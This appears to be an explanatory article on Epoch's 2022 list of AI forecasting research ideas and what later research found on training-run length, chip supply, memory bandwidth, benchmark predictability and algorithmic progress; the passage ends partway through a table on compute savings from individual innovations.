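# Epoch's 2022 list of AI forecasting research ideas, and what became of its questions

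## What the list was and what it asked

Epoch (now Epoch AI) is a research organisation that gathers data on artificial intelligence and uses it to forecast how AI will develop. On 17 November 2022 three of its staff, Jaime Sevilla, Anson Ho and Lennart Heim, published "AI Forecasting Research Ideas", a list of 19 projects for students and research interns. Thirteen days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the four years since, researchers at Epoch and elsewhere have answered some of the 19 questions in detail, but nobody seems to have worked on some of the others.

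Seven people, including the three authors, had founded Epoch earlier in 2022. In the founding announcement, they said they aimed to clarify when and how transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to collect figures on the past two decades of machine learning and extrapolate them, and to build quantitative models of when advanced AI would come. They expected to use the trends as inputs to the models, and the models to decide which trends to study. The research group Rethink Priorities was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, and Epoch worked closely with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

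Epoch's first study of training covered more than 100 models, and Epoch now tracks over 3,700, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, takes its counts of notable models and its figures on worldwide chip capacity from Epoch. Sevilla is now Epoch's chief executive, Ho is a senior researcher there, and Heim has left.

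Sevilla, Ho and Heim call *AI Forecasting Research Ideas* the result of "a quick brainstorming and curation" and ask readers to read it critically. They wrote it in a personal capacity. They describe each project in about a paragraph and rate it easy, medium or hard, but warn that the real difficulty depends on the reader's background. They also point to Epoch's database and its calculator for estimating training compute, which a student could use to start right away. Because the list is a live Google document, its wording may have changed since 2022. In a copy from November 2025, the outline at the end omits one of the 19 projects, "software-for-hardware", which may have been added later or had its heading formatted incorrectly.

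### Compute, algorithms and data

Many of the projects concern compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a large group of chips runs continuously for days to months to fit these parameters to data. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens, which average a little less than a word each.

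Forecasters count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a rate that describes a chip's speed. The counts are so large that forecasters think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The biggest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

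A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla. Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs compute of

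C = 6 × N × D.

Setting N to D/20 gives the best amount of data for a fixed budget:

D = √(20 × C / 6).

For 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around the estimates for the largest models of 2023, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute requires only about three times the data. This is useful to forecasters, who can guess how much compute somebody will buy in 2030 and use the formula to work out the size of the model, the data it needs and the error it should reach. The formula doesn't predict whether a lower error will bring any particular skill, and some of the 19 projects are about that question.

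*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) names data, algorithms and compute as the three main factors behind a model's performance. The forecasts account for algorithms as algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute.

Of the three inputs, Epoch gives compute the most weight. It argues that the most useful new algorithms are general methods for using more compute, and that researchers seem to need a lot of compute to find them. It also expects that data will not be the tightest limit for at least a few more years. The argument is weaker on algorithms than on data, and Epoch concedes that AI could improve faster than the report projects if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck. (Google DeepMind, which buys a great deal of compute, commissioned the report, though the conclusions are Epoch's.)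 Epoch also has a practical reason to emphasize compute, which Sevilla and colleagues describe as "very predictive of performance and relatively easy to measure". The quality of a dataset is much harder to measure.

Forecasts of when transformative or general AI will arrive are called AI timelines. A common way to make one is to estimate how much compute such a system would need with today's methods, then project when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms will make it feasible. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" method derives the compute requirement from estimates of computation in nature, such as how much evolution performed.

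### The 19 projects

The document lists the projects without grouping them. Seven are about computing power, seven about performance and algorithmic progress, and five about timelines. The authors rated four easy, eight medium and seven hard.

| Project | Rating |
|---|---|
| **Computing power** | |
| Collect data on how long training runs last and compare them with Epoch's theoretical maximum | Easy |
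| Trace the bandwidth, latency and price of computer memory over time | Easy |
| Work out which chips supplied what share of the available compute in each year from 2010 to 2020 | Easy |
| Investigate a possible successor to today's hardware, such as optical computing or 3D chip stacking | Medium |
| Build an open-source profiler, a tool that measures how much compute a program uses | Hard |
| Estimate how fast chip production and data centres could expand if prices rose, say, tenfold | Hard |
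| Work out whether compute would get cheaper if chips stopped improving | Hard |
| **Performance and algorithmic progress** | |
| Collect samples that show how text and image generation have improved since about 2000 | Easy |
| Extend Lukas Finnveden's 2020 extrapolation of language models' scores to more benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) | Medium |
| Find out how widely AI researchers use scaling laws, and how late they took them up | Medium |
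| List the major algorithmic innovations of the past 20 years | Medium |
| Explain the "parameter gap", the lack of notable models with 10 to 100 billion parameters | Medium |
| Test Alyssa Vance's argument that progress on a task from one model to the next is unpredictable | Hard |
| Measure how much compilers and other low-level software have sped up training | Hard |
| **Timelines** | |
| List past paradigm changes in AI and derive a base rate from them | Medium |
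| Redo the Median Group's timelines model, which counts the insights still missing, with better data | Medium |
| Rerun Anders Sandberg's 2014 simulation of when brain emulation will arrive | Medium |
| Reassess evolution's total computation as a yardstick for training general AI | Hard |
| Write detailed, technically plausible stories ("vignettes") about AI development | Hard |

The easy projects all involve collecting things, such as durations, prices, chip counts, and examples of machine-made text and pictures. The hard ones have less in common. The profiler is ordinary software engineering, while the supply-chain question requires understanding firms such as ASML, which builds the machines that print chips, and TSMC, which makes the chips. The document doesn't rank the projects by importance, so one labelled easy may well be worth more than one labelled hard.

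Eight of the 19 projects start from a particular earlier estimate or argument that the authors wanted updated or tested. People were already discussing those questions in 2022, and Epoch's own staff were working on several of them, so later work on one of them is weak evidence that the list prompted it. Epoch also mentored students on some related projects. Some projects have a clearer end point than others. The chip-share database has a fixed quantity to fill in for fixed years, while the evolution project requires a judgement on how serious some objections are, which people could argue about indefinitely.

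### Training data, the missing subject

No project is about training data, which comes up only as a constraint that anyone writing the fictional vignettes should bear in mind. The likeliest explanation is that Epoch had just studied the topic. A week earlier, the list's three authors had joined Pablo Villalobos and two other colleagues in publishing *Will we run out of data?*. It estimated that the largest language datasets were growing by more than 50% a year, while the stock of high-quality text (books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, filtered web pages) was growing by only 4 to 5%. It concluded that models would use up the high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. Still, *Will we run out of ML data?*, the summary on Epoch's website (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute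 by 2040.

Epoch soon moved the date, because carefully filtered web text proved at least as good for training as curated collections, and developers could reuse the same text several times with little loss. The June 2024 revision of Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032 for when models will have used all of it. Late 2026 falls within that interval, and the question is still unsettled. Stanford HAI reports that some leading researchers believe good human text has already run out, and there is no definitive evidence that machine-written text can fully replace it in pre-training, the initial stage of training on general material. The gains from repeating text fade after about four passes, according to earlier work that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reviews. The best recipe in *Pre-training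 under infinite compute* (2025) needed about a fifth as much data as the standard one, though the main experiment used only 200 million tokens. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch argues that human text may run out by 2030 but data will not, because developers can use compute to generate material for training models to reason. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. For much of the rest, companies need human experts, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts their spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year.

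### The reception and the second list

The list drew little public discussion. *AI Forecasting Research Ideas* (Sevilla and lennart, 2022; "lennart" is Heim's user name) received a score of 78 and a few comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ethan Caballero, whose paper on "broken" scaling laws had just appeared, pointed the authors to its section on the limits of extrapolation. Another reader asked whether Epoch had considered strategic foresight, which means preparing plans for many plausible futures instead of trying to predict one.

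*Some open questions of AI forecasting* (Sevilla, January 2024) is a successor to the 2022 list, written for a slightly different reader, an "entrepreneurial person" with a day or two to spare. It has 31 questions under three headings: training requirements, drivers and bottlenecks, and societal impacts. A star marks the 12 that some colleagues found especially interesting. Unlike the 2022 list, it doesn't rate the questions by difficulty, though Sevilla warns that answering many of them will require new concepts and methods.

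Three questions from 2022 return in 2024, none of them with a star. The one about major innovations is now much more specific. In 2022 the goal was a big list of innovations, drawn from the literature or from a survey of experts. In 2024 Sevilla wanted to measure each innovation by its "compute equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to multiply compute to get the same improvement without it. Sevilla also doubted that one factor is enough. Some advances, including Chinchilla's, save proportionally more compute as models grow, so measurements on small models would understate the gain at the frontier. The other two questions changed less. One is about the base rate of paradigm shifts in AI, now over the coming decade, and the other is about what might succeed CMOS, the transistor technology used in today's chips.

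Most of the rest is new. Data now has its own entry, on how to measure quality, such as how many tokens of Reddit are worth a given number from Wikipedia. Several questions are about why inference, or running a finished model, has become cheaper. A larger group of economic questions covers which jobs could be automated, what happens to wages, and how a benchmark score relates to productivity at work. Sevilla also asks whether scaling laws will still describe AI agents, systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision, or whether agents will need their own. Brain emulation, the evolutionary yardstick and memory prices are gone, without explanation. Of the seven questions about computing power, only the one about new chip technology is left.

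## Questions about computing power: training time, chips, memory and supply

Of the seven projects on computing power, the one about training run lengths has the fullest answer. Three months before the list came out, Epoch had calculated a theoretical maximum of 14 to 15 months, which Sevilla and colleagues wanted students to check. The answer also has some bearing on regulation, because a developer could start and finish a short run between visits if a government inspected data centres every few months.

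### How long a training run can usefully last

The limit comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They imagine a developer who has a fixed budget, must finish a model by a deadline T, and has to choose a start date S. An early start gives the chips more time to run, while a late start gets better chips for the same money. Suppose that price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, grows as e^(gS), where g is the yearly growth rate. The compute per dollar that the developer gets by the deadline is then proportional to

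F(S) = (T − S) × e^(gS).

At the best start date the derivative is zero:

e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g.

The best length for a training run depends only on how fast chips improve, not on the deadline or the size of the budget. Epoch had estimated that chip price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. That is a continuous growth rate of about 0.281 a year, which makes the longest sensible run about 43 months.

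Algorithms also improve while a developer waits. The best measurement available in 2022 was a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7x a year, which adds 0.541 to the growth rate. Together with the improvement in chips, that makes 0.822, and 1/0.822 of a year is just under 15 months. Budgets were growing even faster, so a developer who waits for a bigger budget has even less reason to start early.

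| What improves over time | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 43 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 15 months |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Epoch added the last row in May 2026. A developer who can add new chips partway through a training run doesn't need to delay the start to benefit from next year's spending. The training method is harder to change mid-run, so better algorithms remain a reason to wait.

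Sevilla and colleagues argue that their model applies even though developers rarely have a fixed deadline. Many labs start runs at different times, so whichever lab releases the most compute-intensive model in a given quarter will be one whose run was close to the best length. They concede that the model doesn't fit developers who rent a small part of a cloud provider's capacity. Those developers would do best to wait until just before the deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of chips.

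In spring 2023 a student from the Harvard AI Safety Team tested the model in a mentorship programme run by Epoch, with Epoch's Pablo Villalobos as mentor. This is one of the few cases where work on a project clearly came out of Epoch's mentoring, although the resulting post, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, doesn't mention the list. The student merged several Epoch datasets into one with 746 training runs but could use only 95, mostly because training times were missing. The longest remaining run, from 2019, lasted six months. That exceeded the tightest version of the limit, which the student had lowered to 5.4 months using a newer estimate of algorithmic progress, but not the other versions.

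The assumptions behind them held up less well. The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. For runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average was three years. Developers who were delaying their runs to get better hardware would be unlikely to use chips this old. The student also found that longer runs got much more compute per dollar and concluded that developers could have gained by training for longer. This is weaker evidence, since compute per dollar is speed per dollar multiplied by length, and the lengths in the dataset vary by several orders of magnitude. The student acknowledges in the post that the correlation is unsurprising.

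The student had two main explanations for the poor fit. First, new chips arrive in jumps every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains the developer nothing. Second, chips are still worth a lot after the run ends, but the model includes their full price in the cost of a single run. The second problem seems more serious. If developers could rent or resell any number of chips for any length of time, their best strategy under the model would be to wait until the last moment and then train on an enormous cluster. That is impossible in practice because training can't be split across unlimited chips. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, also told the student that hardware and software progress are too unpredictable for this kind of planning.

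The student was more than 95% confident that the model doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths, but still found most of its limits plausible. These conclusions are compatible because many other models would also predict that few runs last longer than a year.

Someone from Epoch later agreed in the comments that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. They still defended an upper bound of about a year on training runs, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. By then the largest runs often took up to 90 days, and run lengths had been growing by around 30% a year. At that rate, they would reach nine months by 2030.

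In 2025 Epoch AI redid the comparison for 38 frontier language models, meaning models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Their training time had grown by 1.4x a year since 2020. (The rate is lower, 1.2x a year since 2010, for Epoch AI's broader set of notable models.) Epoch also updated the limit. With price-performance rising 1.35x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, the calculation is

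1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 0.715 years,

or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. On these trends frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could slow after that unless developers add chips faster.

The limit is less strict than the date suggests. Under the 2025 inputs, a run of six months or a year gets about 94% as much from each dollar as a run of 8.6 months, so a developer with another reason to train for a year wouldn't lose much. The 2025 calculation leaves out growing budgets, on the grounds that developers can add newly bought chips during a run. But the case that Epoch added in 2026 shows that growing budgets still matter when algorithms are improving. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate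 for budgets, the formula for that case gives about 6.6 months, which the trend line would have crossed in mid-2026.

The 651 runs that the student threw out also show why Sevilla, Ho and Heim wanted a profiler. They blamed poor reporting of compute partly on a lack of good tools, and suggested building a profiler into a framework such as PyTorch, which many researchers use to write their models. They hoped that easier measurement would make reporting normal and so give governments something to act on. Heim already had a long draft on the subject. Without such reports, the student had to estimate compute from training time and the chip's peak speed, assuming that every run used 30% of that speed. PyTorch now includes a tool that counts a program's FLOP. The European Union's AI Act requires the technical documentation for many general-purpose models to include training compute.

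### Which chips supply the compute

Sevilla, Ho and Heim wanted the chip-share database to learn how new chips had replaced old ones between 2010 and 2020. Epoch has since built a similar database for later years, *AI Chip Sales*, which covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 (with a partial quarter before that), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024.

The method starts from financial figures because chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the revenue from computing products among chip types with the help of the company's comments to investors, then uses estimated prices to work out how many chips were sold. Epoch converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares how many operations per second each chip can perform at peak in 8-bit arithmetic,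 a low-precision format now common in both training and inference. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. The Nvidia figures have at least one outside check. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch's central estimates for the H100 and its successor, the H200, add up to about 4.3 million.

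Adding up the central estimates in the January 2026 data from Epoch AI gives each chip family's share of the computing power sold:

| Chip family | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 7% | – | – |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 78% | 50% | 7% |
| Nvidia H20 | – | 3% | 1% |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | – | 10% | 54% |
| Google TPUs | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Amazon | no data | 10% | 10% |
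| AMD | no data | 10% | 5% |
| Huawei | no data | 3% | 4% |

The H100 and its close relatives fell from more than 75% of sales to about 7% in only two years. Some of the fall between 2023 and 2024 is an artefact, because the data include three of the companies only from 2024, but Epoch thinks those companies had accounted for less than 10% of production.

These are shares of sales, but the original question was about the chips in use. Epoch doesn't subtract chips that owners retire. It argues that this hardly affects the total, because sales grow so quickly that chips from the last two years make up most of the stock. That's a good reason to ignore retirement when counting compute, but a study of chip replacement would need data on it. An H100 sold in 2023 may well still be running in 2026. The data also doesn't cover any of the decade the project named, 2010 to 2020.

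Estimates of total chip sales are firmer than those of how chips are replaced. The computing power sold per quarter has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting the servers and buildings around them. Epoch AI later estimated that roughly 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were in operation, assuming chips take three months to install. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of those. Sales have kept rising in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, compared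 with about 0.8 million TPU equivalents in the same quarter of 2025.

### Memory

Epoch's list includes a project on memory's bandwidth (the rate at which it delivers data), latency (the delay before data arrive) and price. Memory matters because a chip can't compute while it waits for data, and because developers need memory to hold a model's parameters and the intermediate results of training. Epoch's conversion to H100-equivalents doesn't account for memory. It counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same peak speed, even though the H200 has 76% more memory.

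The question about memory bandwidth has the clearest answer. Epoch researchers found in 2023 that memory bandwidth per chip doubled about every 4.1 years, while computing speed per chip doubled about every 2.3 years. At those rates, chips become about 20 times faster at arithmetic over a decade but only about five times faster at fetching data from memory.

Total memory bandwidth across all chips has grown much faster, mainly because companies have bought many more chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside an AI chip to feed it data quickly. This gave a total of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, growing by 4.0 to 4.5x a year. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch had to estimate the split from news reports and company statements. These suggested that the H200's share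 rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025.

The 4.0 to 4.5x figure for memory bandwidth isn't directly comparable with the 3.3x for computing power, because the bandwidth figure appears to describe the accumulated total and the computing figure describes quarterly sales. They therefore don't show that memory is catching up. The bandwidth series also doesn't cover latency or price.

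Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026, compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Chip counts in H100-equivalents therefore understated recent growth in capacity for this kind of work by nearly half. Agents need a lot of memory because they work through long documents and long histories of their own actions, and the chip has to keep data about all of that text in memory. Despite the faster growth, Epoch argues that a shortage of compute is probably near if current trends continue, especially for long-context work. It expects the price of access to the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

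### Supply and price

Sevilla, Ho and Heim asked how far suppliers could expand if prices rose tenfold, and wanted answers for one, five and ten years ahead. Epoch's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined several possible limits on production, including fabrication, HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. But it projected how production would grow on suppliers' existing path, not what they could do at ten times the price. That is harder to estimate because nobody has observed such a price.

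The boom after ChatGPT gives some idea of how chip supply responds to higher spending. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose ninefold, from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the one ending January 2025. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's yearly sales grew from about 0.8 million chips to 3.8 million over roughly the same period. The newer chips were also much faster, so the computing power sold rose about twelvefold. This happened without a tenfold rise in price. Buyers paid more for each chip, but the price of a given amount of computing power fell. By Epoch's figures, an A100 cost about $38,000 per H100-equivalent, an H100 $25,000 and a B200 about $15,000.

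These figures probably overstate the industry's ability to expand. Epoch infers the chip counts from revenue and assumed prices, so an error in the prices would distort the counts too. Nvidia also started from a small base and could take over factory capacity previously used for other products, which no company can keep doing forever. The five- and ten-year answers depend much more on how quickly firms can build new factories and the machines that go in them, and Nvidia's sales are weak evidence of that.

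A related project was to study what would happen to prices if chips stopped improving. Heim had argued in 2021 that compute could still get cheaper for a while. Designing a chip and preparing to manufacture it involve large one-off costs. When a better chip arrives every year or two, the maker has to recover those costs quickly, which keeps prices high. If progress stalled, the maker could sell the same design for many years, spread the costs over more units and cut the price. The larger volume would also bring further savings.

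The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it on the current market because price-performance is still rising. Epoch's sales data are little help because they use one average price for each type of chip throughout its life. The size of the effect would matter for the training-run model, in which g measures speed per dollar and so includes falling prices. If chips got neither faster nor cheaper and algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, the longest useful run would be about 11 months. If Heim is right, it would stay closer to 8.6 months for some time after chips stopped getting faster.

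The last project was about possible successors to today's hardware, such as crossbar computation (arithmetic inside a grid of memory cells), optical computing (calculation with light) and 3D chip stacking. Stacking is already partly in use, since HBM is a stack of memory chips. But the overall trend shows no change of paradigm so far. Epoch's estimate of annual growth in price-performance was about 1.32x in 2022 and 1.35x in 2025, a difference well within the uncertainty of the later estimate.

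## Questions about predicting performance and measuring algorithmic progress

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token of a text, but they don't predict its particular skills. Two of the seven projects in this group were about predicting skills such as arithmetic from loss or training compute.

### Predicting test scores

Lukas Finnveden had made an early attempt, which Sevilla and colleagues wanted a student to extend to more benchmarks. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used the scores OpenAI had published for eight versions of GPT-3. Finnveden plotted the scores against loss because plotting them against model size would have been misleading, as OpenAI had trained all eight versions on the same 300 billion tokens, which was more data than was efficient. He rescaled each score from 0 for random guessing to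 1 for the best possible result, and drew a separate trend line for each of 11 categories of test. He then used an OpenAI scaling law to calculate the parameters, data and compute needed to reach any future loss.

Most categories improved at similar rates, but on arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores didn't improve among the small models and then rose very fast. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, which account for the fact that a score can't exceed 100%, and took the S-curves as the better median guess. The S-curve predictions seemed more likely to be too low than too high, because the data showed little sign of leveling off yet.

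Two years later, Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) checked the trends against PaLM, a much larger Google model. It found that the average across all categories was on trend, but three categories were below their trend lines and one well-known set of language tests was above. Finnveden didn't rely much on the average, because the weighting of the tests was arbitrary, and had expected two years of better methods to help PaLM more. GPT-4 gave a similar result in 2023. On the four benchmarks with usable scores, it was on trend on average, above trend on school science questions and below trend on two of the others.

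Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, looked at individual tasks and was much more pessimistic. Vance compared each task's gain from a small model to a medium one with its gain from the medium model to a large one. If some tasks are easier for AI to learn, the two gains should be correlated. But the correlation was about zero for DeepMind's Gopher model, both on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. It was also about zero from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second.

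Many commenters blamed noise. Plenty of MMLU subjects have only around 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 5 points. Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative, because a lucky score for the medium model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. That's correct, but it also weakens the pessimistic conclusion. If the errors are independent,

Cov(measured gains) = Cov(true gains) − Var(error in the medium model's score).

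If all three scores contained only noise of equal size, the correlation would be −0.5. A correlation of zero therefore means that the true gains are positively correlated, by about enough to cancel the effect of the noise. Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. It is a bit of a coincidence, but three of the comparisons involve Gopher, so there are fewer independent results than graphs.

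The list suggested forecasting "jumpy" progress by using a measure that changes more smoothly. "Beyond the Imitation Game", the paper that introduced BIG-bench, had found that tasks with jumpy progress usually have such a measure. Suppose a test gives credit only if all five digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score 59%. Accuracy per digit may rise steadily while the test score seems to leap. A forecaster could extrapolate the accuracy per digit and convert it back to a test score, although the conversion magnifies small errors. Predicting 85% per digit when the truth is 80% gives a test score of 44% instead of 33%.

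David Owen of Epoch tested predictability more directly in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Using 11 model families that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute, Owen fitted curves to the smaller models and predicted the scores of larger ones. Predictions across one order of magnitude of compute were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks, which was still better than chance. This is consistent with both earlier results, since averaging removes much of the noise that obscured Vance's comparisons, and Finnveden's averages were also more predictable than the separate categories.

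Better measures and more averaging can't remove every surprise. Ethan Caballero's "broken" scaling laws describe performance as a series of straight segments on a logarithmic plot, joined at breaks where the slope changes. Caballero argues that a sharp break can't be predicted from data that stop well before it, because those data would look the same if no break were coming. For example, someone extrapolating GPT-3's arithmetic performance from only its smallest versions would have drawn a flat line.

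### One scale for many benchmarks

Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it also can't tell them apart or show further progress. To address this, Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2025. The index grew out of research that Google DeepMind funded and took part in, described in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

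It works somewhat like an IQ test. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score that a model should get is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 capability points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

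Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, so it can compare two models that were never run on the same test through other models that were run on both tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch has replaced its original statistical method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes the mean and a 90% interval. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a mean of 142.7 and an interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

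Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figure for models without this ability is 6 points a year. Over two years the difference is 16 points, most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This change of pace looks a lot like one of Caballero's breaks, and a forecaster who had extended the slower trend in 2024 would have badly underestimated progress.

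It is harder to say how much faster progress became, because the size of a point depends on the model behind the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes this objection, comparing the index with IQ. Epoch AI partly agrees, and considers absolute slopes meaningless but changes in slope meaningful. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very good at its speciality.

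Comparing the index with a measure in more natural units provides a partial check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of that length. At 14 points a year, the length would double about every four months.

Some people have started forecasting with this kind of model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the single scale into four and adds estimates of human performance. If the trend stays linear, AI passes the top human groups on "fluid intelligence" in 2027 and 2028. But four of the ten fitting runs converged on a different solution, which shifts the crossing dates by months to years. Those dates haven't arrived, so this isn't yet a test like Finnveden's with PaLM.

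### From a catalogue of breakthroughs to a yearly rate

The list also asked for a catalogue of the major algorithmic innovations of the past two decades, showing how often they occur and how much each one matters. Epoch's staff mostly studied the combined effect of such innovations instead. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Two of the list's authors, Ho and Sevilla, worked on the paper with researchers from MIT.

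They began with Chinchilla's scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. They added progress over time by treating a model published t years after a reference date as if it had N × e^(at) parameters and D × e^(bt) tokens, where a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Since compute is proportional to N × D, better methods multiply its effect by e^((a+b)t), and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

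In their fit, Ho and colleagues attribute the effects of size to compute and data, and any remaining improvement over time to better methods. They used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is a gain of about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, the rate Epoch used in its 2025 limit on training runs. For 2014 to 2023, the researchers extrapolate a total gain of about 22,000x from the combined estimates of their ten best-fitting statistical models, whose median halving time is slightly shorter, at 7.8 months. Physical compute grew about a million times over the same period, so they credit compute with most of the improvement.

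They had good reasons to be careful with the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. Models also grew as methods improved, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The calculation doesn't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, and it assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result a lot in either direction. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, and says that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

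### Whether the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where the 22,000x came from. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they trained small models and removed or replaced one improvement at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements and the change of architecture together gave a gain of 7.9x, less than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Even after the researchers added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total for small models was below 100x.

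Their explanation is that a few innovations are worth much more at large scale. The main one is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which began to replace an older kind of network called the LSTM in 2017. Suppose that the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) for an LSTM and C^(−q) for a transformer, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The gain from switching is therefore proportional to

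C^(q/p − 1).

If q is larger than p, the gain grows as companies buy more compute, even without new inventions. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9x at a loss that very small models can reach to 29x at a lower loss. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the 2023 level on the trend for notable models, the total gain is 3,360x. Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

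| Innovation | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Better datasets | up to 3x |
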